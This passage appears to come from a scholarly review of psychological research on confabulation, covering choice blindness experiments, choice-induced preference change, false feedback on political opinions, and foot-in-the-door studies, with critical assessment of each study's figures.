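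P.S. gave a sincere, fluent and false explanation of his own act, with no sign that he felt any information was missing. But if his brain had been intact, the corpus callosum would have passed on the snowy scene, and he could have given the right answer. The experiment therefore can't show how often people with intact brains confabulate. Applying it to the kettle shopper assumes that the shelf's influence is as hidden from her as the snow was from P.S., and evidence for that must come from studies of people like her. Researchers have also tested only a few split-brain patients, whose brains may have developed unusually after years of epilepsy.

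### A swapped trial, step by step

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, observed that nobody was continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work with new experiments. They had already devised a method that can catch a mistaken explanation in a single person with an intact brain. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, borrowed a card trick for it. On a swapped trial, in which the experimenter secretly presents the rejected option as the participant's own choice, the steps were:

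1. The experimenter holds up photographs of two women's faces. Behind each photograph is a hidden card showing the other face.
2. The participant points to the face he or she finds more attractive.
3. The experimenter lays the photographs face down and slides the hidden card across the table, covering the original with a sleeve.
4. About two seconds after last seeing the faces, the participant picks up the card, which shows the rejected face, and explains the choice.

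Johansson and colleagues tested 120 people on 15 pairs of faces each and swapped the faces in three of the pairs. They excluded two people who saw through the trick because the experimenter had performed it badly, leaving 354 swapped trials. Participants noticed 46 of these swaps (13 percent) immediately. Afterwards, the researchers asked each participant increasingly pointed questions, explained the trick, and let anyone who claimed to have noticed something pick out the swapped faces. Even counting people who also picked out faces that had not been swapped, participants detected at most 26 percent of the swaps. The researchers call this failure to report a swap "choice blindness".

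People noticed more swaps when they could look at the faces for as long as they liked, but they did no better when the two faces were less alike. Of those who noticed nothing, 84 percent were confident that they would notice if someone swapped the faces.

Some of the explanations cannot be true. One participant chose a blond woman, received the picture of a dark-haired one, and gave the dark hair as the reason. Another, however, mentioned a smile while looking at a solemn face, and so seems to have been giving the original reason. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between those explanations and the rest.

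Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that ordinary explanations are mostly confabulated too, since they resemble the explanations people give for choices they didn't make. The resemblance doesn't establish this. If I believe I chose the face in my hand, I will describe what I like about it in the same tone whether or not I really chose it.

In 2010, the same team used the method in a supermarket. Shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, said which they preferred, then tried what was supposed to be their favorite again and explained the choice. The containers had a compartment at each end, and the experimenters turned them over before the second try, so that shoppers got the jam or tea they had rejected. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

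In 2012 the same team tested whether people would notice reversals of their own moral opinions. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements from 1 to 9, for example that a society should put its citizens' welfare before their personal integrity. Some rated general principles and others rated statements about issues then in the news. The paper form secretly changed two statements into their opposites and left the ratings the same. The experimenter then read out the statements and asked participants to explain their ratings. They immediately spotted about a third of the reversed principles and nearly half of the reversed statements on current issues, but 69 percent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Nearly a third of the reversed statements that participants had rated 1 or 9, the most extreme ratings, also went unnoticed.

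### Noticing without saying so

James Moore and Patrick Haggard objected in 2006 that participants may notice a swap and keep quiet. The experimenter has just handed them a card as the one they chose, so pointing out the swap would mean accusing the experimenter of a mistake or a trick. If participants give reasons for the swapped face only to be polite, those reasons are insincere and so are not confabulations.

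*Choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people* (2024) tested whether social pressure explains missed swaps by comparing 18 autistic adults, whom the researchers expected to be less sensitive to it, with 32 other adults. Both groups missed swaps equally often, even though the experimenter had pointed out a box to tick if the face was not the one they meant to choose. But both groups detected so few swaps that a real difference could have been hard to see.

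*The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2023) reports a computer experiment in which 80 participants chose between two faces. After each choice, they saw a face and could press a button to say they preferred the other one. They accepted the wrong face 77 percent of the time when the computer secretly swapped the faces, but only 27 percent of the time when it dragged the mouse cursor to the wrong face. This suggests that participants were willing to complain, though they may have found it easier to complain about a faulty mouse than about an experimenter's mistake.

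In a further condition, the computer dragged the cursor to the wrong place but then showed the face the participant had wanted. Participants rejected that face 59 percent of the time. Politeness can't explain this, because agreeing would have been polite and correct. They seem to have inferred their choice from where the cursor went, much as the man in Bem's example infers his taste in bread from what he eats.

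Other results support Moore and Haggard. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments in which participants reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed incompetent. The experiments do not show whether these participants noticed more swaps or only felt freer to mention them. The first is possible because a seemingly incompetent experimenter may make people check more carefully, or trust their own memory over what they are shown.

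*Restoring sight in choice blindness*, published by Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues in December 2025, reported two experiments designed to separate them. The team tested 64 people on a computer. Each person made 30 choices, and the computer swapped eight of them. Participants looked at the supposed choice for five seconds before explaining it. The first experiment used color photographs, and the second used black-and-white faces, as in the card trick. Afterwards, the team revealed the swaps and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet.

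| | Photographs (41 people) | Faces (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Unreported swaps picked out later | 115 of 138 (83%) | 20 of 68 (29%) |
| Swaps neither reported nor picked out | 7% | 26% |

Ten people did not mention any swaps during the first experiment but later said they had noticed them. Nine said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for the picture on the screen. If so, those eight were knowingly playing along, and their explanations were not confabulations.

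Grassi and colleagues estimate that people noticed 65.5 percent of the swaps they did not report. That figure pools two very different experiments, and the rate for faces was only 29 percent. Picking out a swap later is also imperfect evidence that someone noticed it earlier. A person who has just learned about the swaps may look at a pair again, see that she prefers the other picture, and infer that the computer swapped them.

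The team also measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised or aroused. In both experiments, pupils widened more after swaps than after ordinary choices, even when people did not report the swap at the time. The evidence is less clear for swaps that people neither reported nor picked out later. Pupils widened after these swaps when the pictures were faces, but the increase was not reliable with photographs, for which there were only 16 such trials, from 11 people.

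A wider pupil also doesn't show that someone knew about the swap. Pärnamets and colleagues found the same widening in 2023 and attributed it to mental effort in people unaware of any change. Grassi and colleagues argue that their own participants' later reports make this explanation unlikely. Their argument works well for the photographs, where nearly everyone could identify the swaps, but less well for faces that nobody picked out even after learning about the trick.

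### Error or change of mind

Someone who misses a swap may still be right about her preferences. Suppose the kettle shopper chooses a steel kettle, but the cashier packs an enamel one by mistake and she doesn't notice. At home, she tells her friend that she chose the enamel one because its color suits her kitchen. On the choice-error reading, she still prefers the steel kettle, and she is wrong about both what she chose and what she likes.

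In 2014, the philosopher Dominic Lopes proposed another reading of the face experiments. People who believe they chose a face may come to prefer it because of that belief. On this choice-change reading, the shopper now really prefers the enamel kettle, and the color is a true reason for that preference, but she is wrong to think she preferred it all along.

One argument for this reading is that people's later choices sometimes follow the swapped option, which would be odd if the reasons they gave described nothing in them. This reading also explains why strong opinions are harder to reverse. In *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 118 people answered political questions and then had to explain some answers that the researchers had reversed. They corrected 58.4 percent of the reversals. Only the extremity of their original answer predicted a correction, while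 political awareness and a preference for consistency did not. Someone near the middle of the scale needs a smaller change to reach a new opinion, though she may also just remember her old one less well.

A change in preference after a choice does not make a false account of that choice true. "I like this one because of its color" can be true of her new preference, but "I chose it because of its color" is still false, because the color of the enamel kettle had nothing to do with her choice in the shop. In the notation used earlier, N is false on both readings, and the readings differ over whether R is a reason she now has.

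A person can also change her mind knowingly. One of Grassi's participants called a choice "a 50:50 decision", and another said that two pictures were alike but that this one looked more vivid. If they noticed the swap, decided the other picture would do and explained why, they were not mistaken about their preferences, but they let the experimenter believe something false about their first choice.

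### How much confabulation is left

In the card trick, participants did not mention 308 of the 354 swaps at the time. The face experiment by Grassi and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how many of these they silently noticed. If the 29 percent rate applies, they noticed about 90, and about 60 percent of all swaps went unnoticed. But the later test misses some noticed swaps, because participants in the face experiment picked out only 53 percent of those they had reported aloud. Correcting for this raises silent noticing to about 56 percent and lowers the unnoticed share to just under 40 percent. With the rate for photographs, the unnoticed share would be only about 14 percent. Applying these rates from a screen experiment to a card trick is a guess, partly because people who see eight swaps have more chance to become suspicious than people who see three.

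A good part of choice blindness with faces is probably real, but much less than the 87 percent that the immediate reports suggest. Some explanations of unnoticed swaps are also not clearly false, because many participants said something like "she has a nice face", which could apply to both women. The best cases of confabulation come from people who showed no sign of having noticed the swap and cited a feature that the face they originally chose did not have.

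Confabulation also seems rarer when people know or care about what they are choosing. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children noticed about 85 percent of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate, and another in which people caught nearly all the changes to their answers about their own rule-breaking. The survey of moral opinions is a partial exception, since some people defended the opposite of an opinion to which they had given the most extreme rating. Otherwise, mistakes are most common with strangers' faces and new jams, where people have little to go on except what they seem to have done. Bem expected people to infer their attitudes from their behavior under this condition.

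## How a false account of a past choice changes later ones

Someone who doesn't notice that the face she chose has been swapped for the one she rejected, and then explains why she chose it, holds a false belief about her own choice. If that belief guides her, she should be more likely to pick the face she first rejected when she sees the same pair again. Psychologists had been studying a simpler question since 1956, when Jack Brehm tested whether people like a thing more after they have chosen it. Results from hundreds of participants seemed to show that they do. But Brehm's method could produce this result even if nobody's liking had changed. The later experiments with swapped choices matter partly because they avoid this problem.

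### Why stable preferences seem to shift

Brehm's method, the free-choice paradigm, has three steps:

1. Participants rate a set of items, such as household goods or posters.
2. The experimenter asks them to choose between two items that they rated about equally.
3. They rate all the items again.

After choosing between two items, people usually rate the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower. Dissonance theorists explained this as a way of easing the discomfort of giving up the rejected item's good points. In Bem's theory, people see what they chose and infer that they like it.

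Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that the ratings would spread apart even if neither process occurred. Ratings are imprecise, so people often like one of two equally rated items more, and their choice shows which one they already preferred.

In a made-up example, a woman's liking for any poster is either 5 or 7, both equally common, and never changes. Each rating she gives is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. The experimenter picks two posters that she rated 6, so each is either a 5 that she overrated or a 7 that she underrated. She always chooses the one she likes more.

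| Her real liking for the two posters | Chance | The one she chooses | The one she rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 5 | 25% | 5 | 5 |
| Both 7 | 25% | 7 | 7 |
| One 5 and one 7 | 50% | 7 | 5 |
| Average | | 6.5 | 5.5 |

When she rates the posters again, her errors cancel out on average, so the chosen poster gets 6.5 and the rejected one 5.5. She first rated both 6, so the ratings have moved a full point apart although her liking never changed. As with the shoppers who had a standing taste for quality, a preference that existed beforehand produces both the choice and the later rating.

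Chen and Risen confirmed this with paintings. Some participants rated the paintings twice before choosing one. Their second ratings still shifted in favor of the painting they later chose, and the choice could not have caused a shift that came before it.

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated the experiment with imaginary participants whose preferences never changed. The ratings still spread apart after difficult choices and hardly at all after easy ones. Dissonance theorists had taken this pattern as support for their theory, since a difficult choice should cause more discomfort. But the pattern can appear without any change in preference, because a choice reveals more about existing preferences when the ratings are close. If a person rates one item 9 and another 3, her choice between them reveals almost nothing new.

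Choices may still affect preferences, but because of the artifact an experimenter has to compare the usual procedure with one where the choice comes last, or else prevent the choice from reflecting what people already like. If a coin toss decides which of the two posters the woman believes she chose, both have an average real liking of 6, so their second ratings should stay level. If the ratings still move apart, the cause must be her belief about the choice or something that came with it, such as a longer look at the poster.

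### Choices made without seeing the options

In a 2010 study, Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan told participants that two vacation destinations would flash on a screen too briefly to see, and asked them to choose one anyway. The screen showed only strings of nonsense letters for two milliseconds. After participants pressed a key, two real destinations appeared, with one marked at random as their choice. Participants later gave higher ratings than before to the destinations they believed they had chosen. Their ratings did not rise when a computer openly made the choice for them.

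Nakamura and Kawabata (2013), in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, used the same trick with computer-generated faces to test what kind of choice has this effect. Participants asked to choose the face they preferred came to like the supposedly chosen face more, but liking did not change in another group asked to choose the face they liked less. A further experiment with 21 people mixed requests for the preferred face with requests for the rounder one, and liking rose only after requests for the preferred face.

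So the effect requires the participant to take her choice as a sign of liking, as Bem's theory would predict. Pressing a key and seeing a face marked as the choice is not enough to produce it. But his theory also predicts that people would like a face less after supposedly picking it as the one they disliked, and they didn't.

In another experiment, Nakamura and Kawabata had 22 participants choose between faces, then explained in writing and with a diagram that the choices had been random and could not have reflected any preference. The participants' ratings of the "chosen" faces afterward had still gone up. A false belief about a choice may therefore affect a person's preferences even after the person has stopped believing it. This evidence is weak, because the gap between chosen and rejected faces fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and the experiment had no comparison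 group that was still deceived.

Studies do not always find that blind choices change people's preferences. In *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression*, 44 people made blind choices between landscape pictures, and their ratings of the chosen and rejected pictures did not differ afterwards. The effect that other researchers find is so small that a study of this size would often fail to detect it.

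An older meta-analysis had put the average effect of choosing at *d* = 0.61. Izuma and Murayama found only 0.26 when they pooled the four experiments that had properly dealt with the artifact by 2013. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 artifact-free studies covering 2,191 people and estimated the effect at 0.40, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49. They found no sign that journals' preference for positive results had produced the effect. About a third of the older estimate seems to have come from the artifact. Some artifact-free designs use real choices and compare them with choices made after both ratings, so the 0.40 does not isolate the effect of a false belief about a choice.

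How long the change lasts is less certain. Sharot and her colleagues reported in *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* (2012) that people's ratings of vacation destinations still reflected their choices two and a half to three years later. Izuma and Murayama doubted the comparison behind this claim because the control choices were made three years after the others, when people's consistency in choosing may have changed. Sharot's team also did not report a significant difference from this control at the follow-up.

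### Choosing the wrong face again

The card trick described earlier also lets the experimenter decide which option a person believes she chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) used it in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* to test whether people later choose the face they were wrongly given. Forty participants chose the more attractive of two women's faces in each of 15 pairs. They explained six of these choices, three of them after the experimenter had swapped the faces. Straight after each explanation, they rated the face in their hand and then the other one. Later they chose again from all 15 pairs, with no swaps, and then rated the faces one at a time in random order.

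| | Chose the same face as the first time |
|---|---|
| Normal trials | 93.3% |
| All swapped trials | 56.6% |
| Swaps that participants detected | 82.5% |
| Swaps that they did not detect | 43.8% |

After an undetected swap, people chose the face they had originally rejected more often than the one they had originally chosen. Their ratings also shifted toward the rejected face. In the final round they still rated their original choice higher on average, but by only 0.2 points after a swap, compared with 1.2 points in normal trials.

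Comparing all swapped trials with normal trials is sound because the swapped pairs were chosen at random. Comparing detected with undetected swaps is riskier. People may miss a swap because they had little preference between the two faces, and they could then easily choose differently the second time even without the swap.

But this can't explain much of the result. Participants missed two-thirds of the swaps and changed their minds in only 6.7 percent of normal trials. Even if all those changes had come from the kinds of pairs where people miss swaps, participants would have repeated their choice in such pairs about 90 percent of the time. After undetected swaps, they repeated it 43.8 percent of the time.

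Johansson and colleagues also tested whether people simply came to like the face they had looked at for longer. In a second experiment, 20 participants spent ten seconds holding either the face they had chosen or the one they had rejected, knowing which it was. They repeated their original choice in 88.3 percent of cases after holding the chosen face and 78.3 percent after holding the rejected one. Another 20 participants did the card trick without any ratings, and repeated their original choice in 83.3 percent of normal trials and 61.6 percent of swapped ones.

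Longer exposure may well account for some of the effect. Among people who only held the faces, the drop was 10 points, nearly half of the 22-point drop after swaps. The team concluded that exposure was not the mechanism because the 10-point drop was not statistically significant, but the groups were too small to tell whether it was real. However, people who believed they had chosen the rejected face were significantly more likely to choose it later than people who had only held it.

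In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) raised another concern about the first experiment. Participants had always rated the "chosen" face first, so someone who gave it a high rating to save effort might have stuck to that rating later. This concern does not apply to the experiment without ratings, in which people were also less consistent after a swap.

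Taya and colleagues avoided the problem by moving all the ratings to a separate task. Their 32 participants in Singapore made 20 choices between faces on a computer. They explained ten of these choices, and the computer had swapped the faces in five of those ten. About six minutes later, they rated each face by itself. The table covers the 25 people who rated the faces again about two weeks later. It gives the average difference between their ratings of the faces they had originally chosen and rejected, in standard deviations of each person's ratings.

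| | Same day | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Choice only, no explanation | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained their real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained a swapped choice | 0.38 | 0.55 |

On the first day, people's ratings moved toward whichever face they had explained. After a swap, they still preferred their original choice on average, but by a smaller margin. Two weeks later, the three kinds of trials were indistinguishable.

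Explaining a real choice also widened the gap compared with choosing and moving on. Giving reasons could have caused this, but participants who explained a choice also saw the face again, and the experiment did not separate the two. Johansson and colleagues had the same difficulty, since everyone who received the wrong face also had to explain it.

### Reversed political answers, with and without reasons

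Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, ran two experiments on political opinions in which they misled all participants but asked only half of them for reasons. In the first, 140 people at Lund University in Sweden marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 statements about health care, education and the environment. One was that the state should take back control of elementary schools from local municipalities. The scale ran from complete disagreement to complete agreement, and the team treated it as 100 millimeters long.

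The experimenter then went over four of the answers with each participant. The tablet had secretly moved two of these to the other side of the midpoint. All participants read each statement aloud and said where their mark was and whether it meant they agreed. The experimenter also asked half of them why they agreed or disagreed, and listened without responding.

Participants could correct any answer with a button on the screen, and the experimenter pointed this out to anyone who hesitated. They accepted 51.6 percent of the reversals. A few minutes later, and again about a week later, they answered the same questions on paper, mixed with new ones. The team repeated the experiment with 232 people, who accepted 49.6 percent of the reversals.

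The simplest measure is how often people's later answers fell on the opposite side of the midpoint from their original answer:

| | Experiment 1, minutes later | Experiment 1, a week later | Experiment 2, minutes later | Experiment 2, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals that people accepted | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Reversals that people corrected | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Answers the tablet left alone | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

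People had been less confident about the answers whose reversals they accepted than about the ones they corrected. In the first experiment, their confidence averaged 56 out of 100 for accepted reversals and 70 for corrected ones. Uncertain people may cross the midpoint even when their answers haven't been altered. If every crossing among the unaltered answers came from the half whose reversal people would have accepted, about 23 percent of that half would have crossed within a week in the first experiment and about 34 percent in the second. The observed figures of 41 and 47 percent are higher, but the difference is much smaller than it first appears in the table.

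Comparing all the reversed answers with all the unaltered ones avoids this problem, because the tablet picked at random which answers to reverse. Within minutes, a reversal moved people's answers toward the false one by an average of 12.8 millimeters in the first experiment and 12.1 in the second. After a week, the shifts averaged about 5 and 7 millimeters. These averages include people who had corrected the reversal and whose answers hardly moved.

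People's false beliefs about what they had said changed their opinions for at least a week, although much of the change faded. Most of the change did not depend on confabulated reasons, since people who only acknowledged the reversed answer also changed their opinions. Strandberg and colleagues compare this to weighing two records of one's own opinion, a memory of it and the mark on the screen. Someone who trusts both equally will end up halfway between them, which is roughly where people who accepted a reversal were on the first day.

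#### How much the reasons added

Strandberg and colleagues report that the change was much larger when people also gave reasons. They combined both experiments and estimated the shift after an accepted reversal:

| | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the false answer | about 20 mm | about 10 mm |
| Also gave reasons for it | about 30 mm | about 20 mm |

These figures cover only people who accepted the reversal, and acceptance came after the request for reasons. That request may have affected who accepted. People who had to justify a view that was not theirs sometimes got stuck, and the team noticed informally that some began to argue for the false answer and then went back to correct it. In both experiments, people corrected more reversals when they had to give reasons:

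| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals corrected, acknowledging only | 43.6% | 45.7% |
| Reversals corrected, giving reasons | 53.3% | 55.6% |
| Extra shift from reasons, accepted reversals only | 9.6 mm (*p* = .004) | 10.5 mm (*p* = .03) |
| Extra shift from reasons, all reversals | 3.0 mm (*p* = .23) | 3.4 mm (*p* = .085) |

The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if reasons made no difference, and researchers usually require it to be below .05. In both experiments, the extra effect met this standard among accepted reversals but not among all reversals. Only the comparison of all reversals keeps the benefit of random assignment.

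The two groups of accepters may have been different kinds of people. If the request for reasons led some people with firmer opinions to correct the answer, the remaining accepters would have had weaker opinions and would have moved further anyway. The request had no statistically significant effect on correction in the team's models, but the gap in correction rates was about ten points both times.

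The published figures allow a rough check on how much this could matter. Assume that asking for reasons sometimes led people to correct a reversal and never stopped them from correcting one. Then people would accept about 10 percent of reversals only if they didn't have to explain them. These cases could account for the entire extra shift only if people had moved about 30 millimeters away from the false answer after accepting it, which is hard to believe. If they would not have moved at all, the difference between the groups explains about 4 millimeters of the extra shift. That leaves about 6 millimeters in the first experiment and 7 or 8 in the second as the effect of giving reasons on people who accept a reversal either way.

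This fits the results for all reversals. An effect of 6 to 8 millimeters in slightly less than half of the cases averages about 3 millimeters across all reversals, which an experiment of this size can easily miss. The two *p*-values for all reversals, .23 and .085, combine to about .04 by a standard method. Giving reasons therefore probably does add to the change, but only a little compared with the 12 or 13 millimeters that the reversal itself produced, and the evidence for this addition is much weaker than the *p*-value of .004 suggests.

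It is also unclear how reasons would have this effect. In the second experiment, the team timed how long people talked. Among accepted reversals, people who talked longer did not move further, which they might have if they were persuading themselves with one argument after another. Talking time is a crude measure, though, since a person can talk for two minutes and make one point.

Defending an opinion in front of the experimenter may also work as a public commitment, as Strandberg and colleagues acknowledge. The reasons were mostly about policies, and someone who explains why the state should run schools could come to believe the argument, whether or not she thinks she held this opinion all along. No group gave the same amount of explanation on a different subject, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the reasons' content from that of the effort of giving them.

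### Voting intentions

Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, looked for an effect closer to behavior than a shift in questionnaire answers. Shortly before a Swedish general election, with a left-wing and a right-wing coalition in a close race, they asked people how they intended to vote and had them fill in a survey on issues that divided the coalitions. The experimenters then changed the replies by sleight of hand to fit the opposite camp and asked the participants to explain them. Finally, they summed up the survey score and asked about voting intentions again.

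Participants detected no more than 22 percent of the altered replies, and their voting intentions shifted. Johansson and colleagues, several of whom also worked on this study, describe the influence as strong. But the experimenters revealed the trick soon afterwards, so nobody knows whether the new intentions would have lasted until election day. The shift could have come as much from the summary of the score, which in effect told people which side they were on, as from the reasons they had given.

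The result did not carry over to Argentina. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, altered people's political answers there, face to face and online, and found no change in voting intentions. Participants were also less confident about altered replies than unaltered ones, even when they had not detected the change. They may have half noticed that something was wrong, which would make the false answers weaker evidence about what they thought.

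In the United States, members of the Swedish team gave people false feedback about their own comparisons of the 2016 presidential candidates. According to *Depolarizing American voters* (2020), this made people see themselves as more open to the rival candidate, "at least momentarily".

### Reasons given before a choice

Giving reasons can also change a choice when nobody has swapped anything. In an experiment that Timothy Wilson and several colleagues published in 1993, students looked at art prints and humorous posters and picked one to take home. Some of them first had to think about why they liked or disliked the posters. These students chose a humorous poster more often than the others did, and about three weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice.

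Wilson attributed this to the limits of what people can put into words. A student may like a painting without being able to say why, but she can easily say that a picture of a cat is funny. When she looks for reasons, she finds the ones that are easy to state, concludes that she prefers the funny picture, and takes it home. Over the following weeks her original preference returns, and the poster she chose no longer matches it.

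In an earlier experiment, Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate strawberry jams. Students who analyzed their reasons for liking or disliking the jams agreed less with expert tasters than students who simply tasted and rated them.

The poster experiment provides better evidence than the political surveys do that a mistaken explanation of why one likes something can change what one does, because students were randomly assigned to look for reasons or not, and they took a real poster home. However, they gave their explanations before choosing, so they were explaining a current preference, not a past choice. The experiment also did not show that any particular student's reasons were wrong, though the students' later dissatisfaction suggests that many of the reasons were wrong or at least left out most of what mattered.

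### Paid lotteries and the reach of the effect

Economists are particularly interested in whether choices change preferences because they infer what people want from their choices. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, objected that psychologists had mostly studied hypothetical choices between things like faces and holidays, often with deception. Their own experiment used real money and no deception, and a journal reviewed the plan before they collected any data.

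Each participant first made eight choices between a target lottery and another that was obviously better or worse. One target paid £4.70 with a 32 percent chance and £1.50 otherwise. The alternative offered the same prizes, but the chance of winning the larger one was 27 percent in one version of the experiment and 37 percent in the other. Anyone who wanted more money would therefore choose the target in the first version and reject it in the second. Random assignment to a version thus determined whether a participant chose or rejected all eight targets.

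Participants then made eight choices, each between a target and a new lottery that was neither obviously better nor obviously worse. One choice was between the lottery above and one that paid £3.70 with a 38 percent chance and £1.70 otherwise. At the end, the experimenters picked one of the 16 choices at random and paid out the lottery the participant had chosen.

If choosing a thing makes people like it more, participants who had earlier chosen the targets should have picked them more often later than those who had rejected them. On average, the 298 people who had chosen the targets picked 6.05 of the eight, the 288 who had rejected them picked 6.02, and a separate group that had never seen them picked 6.06. The experimenters had excluded people who took an obviously worse lottery at least once, but including them made no difference. The experimenters had planned for 650 people, which would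 have given an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.2. The 586 who remained after the exclusions were slightly fewer than planned, but would almost certainly have been enough to detect an effect of 0.40, the estimate from the artifact-free studies.

In the four harder pairs, between 47 and 72 percent of people chose the target, so many of them could have chosen either option. People who had chosen the target earlier were, on average, less than two percentage points more likely to choose it, a difference within the range of chance.

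Alós-Ferrer and Granic's null result rules out the broad claim that any act of choosing makes people like the chosen option noticeably more. It is weaker evidence about false accounts of a choice, because nobody in the experiment had one. A participant who preferred a 32 percent chance of £4.70 to a 27 percent chance knew exactly why. If she infers her preferences from her behavior, as Bem described, she should discount this choice completely, since anyone would have made it. Self-perception theory therefore predicts the null result. By contrast, people in the face and survey experiments took the choice or answer in front of them as a sign of what they liked or thought.

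Participants also had little need to infer their preferences between lotteries from past choices, because the prizes and odds were on the screen and they could judge each lottery afresh. A face has no such list of properties, and few people have a ready opinion on who should run elementary schools. When people did have a firm opinion, a false account had a limited effect mainly because they did not accept it. In the first political experiment, participants were most likely to correct a reversal when their original answer had been both extreme and confident.

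The evidence that a false account of a past choice changes later ones is strongest for mild preferences and uncertain opinions, over periods from minutes to about a week. It is harder to find out what would happen to a firm preference if someone accepted a false account of it. One test would be to tell people they had made the opposite choice between lotteries they found hard to compare, then let them choose again for money. Experimental economists avoid such tests because participants who expect to be deceived may stop believing that the payments are real.

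## How labels, small commitments and false memories change conduct

The experiments with swapped faces and reversed political answers mostly ended with a rating, an opinion or another choice between the same two things. Psychologists have also tested whether people's views of themselves affect how they spend their time and money and what they eat. To do this, they have asked participants for small favors, given them compliments and awards, and made up childhood illnesses for them. Many measured the conduct carefully but only assumed that participants' views of themselves had changed.

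### Small favors and large ones

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the first experiments on small favors in 1966. A caller asked women in California a few questions about the soaps they used at home. Three days later he asked whether five or six men could come and spend two hours listing everything in their cupboards. Of the women who had answered the soap questions, 53 percent said yes, compared with 22 percent of women who had not been called before. The figure was 33 percent among women who had agreed to answer the questions but were never asked them.

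In the second experiment, the large request was to put a big, ugly sign reading "Drive Carefully" on the front lawn. Only 17 percent of homeowners agreed without an earlier, smaller request. Among those who had accepted a three-inch safe-driving sign two weeks earlier, 76 percent agreed, even though a different person made the second request. Even signing a petition about keeping California beautiful raised the figure to almost half.

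Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect. A stronger interest in road safety can't explain the petition result, so Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who grant a small favor come to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things, though they did not ask their participants whether their view of themselves had changed.

*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports that nobody has found such a large effect since, and describes a direct replication in two countries. In 2003 the small request worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it made no significant difference in either. Older meta-analyses also found weak or inconsistent effects. Arthur Beaman and colleagues concluded in 1983 that nearly half of the studies had found no effect or an effect in the opposite direction. In 1984 James Dillard, John Hunter and Michael Burgoon put the correlation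 between a small first request and later agreement at about 0.17 at best, roughly the difference between 42 and 58 percent of people agreeing.

Burger and Caldwell (2003), in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, measured the change in self-perception that Freedman and Fraser had assumed. They had people sign a petition about homelessness, paid some of them a dollar for it, and told others that they were helpful people. Two days later they asked for volunteers for a canned food drive. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Compliance* reports the basic effect as 51 percent volunteering after the petition, compared with 32 percent without it. Paid signers saw themselves as less altruistic than unpaid signers and volunteered less often, while those told they were helpful saw themselves as more altruistic and volunteered more often.

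Discounting would predict this, since a dollar is enough to explain a signature. But a petition about homelessness is easy to sign, and most of the paid people would presumably have signed it for nothing. If so, "I did it for the dollar" was a false account of the signature, and "I did it because I am a caring person" may often have been no more accurate. People who held the first account tended to volunteer less than people who held the second.

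Burger and Caldwell also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, and concluded that changes in self-concept caused the changes in volunteering. The weakness of this analysis is that the experiment randomly assigned who got the dollar but not how people rated themselves. A generous mood may lead someone both to call herself altruistic and to agree to sort cans, just as a lasting taste for quality could explain both the shopper's remark and her choice of toaster.

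Most other tests have not found this link. Gorassini and Olson reported in 1995 that people rated themselves as more helpful after doing a small favor if it had brought them approval. These new ratings did not predict who would agree to the larger request, although among women, a higher opinion of their own helpfulness before the experiment did. Dolinski (2009) knew of only one direct test of self-perception in this setting that had succeeded. *Self-Inference and the Foot-in-the-Door Technique* describes a field experiment that varied the size of the first request and whether people carried it out or only agreed to it. It concludes that people may infer something from their own compliance, but not in the strict way that self-perception theory requires.

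Burger (1999) had already argued in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* that several processes are involved, including commitment, conformity and the wish to be consistent. Some of them need no change in self-image. For example, a person who said yes last week may say yes again because refusing would now be awkward.

Burger and Guadagno (2003), in *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, found that the foot-in-the-door effect depended on how clear an idea students had of themselves. Signing a letter about homelessness made those with a clear idea more likely to join a food drive a few days later, but made those with an unclear idea less likely to join. Bem's second proposition suggests the opposite, because people with weak inner cues should rely most on what they have done. Perhaps these students do infer something about themselves from signing, but no longer hold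 that view when they get the phone call about the food drive.

### Telling people what they are like

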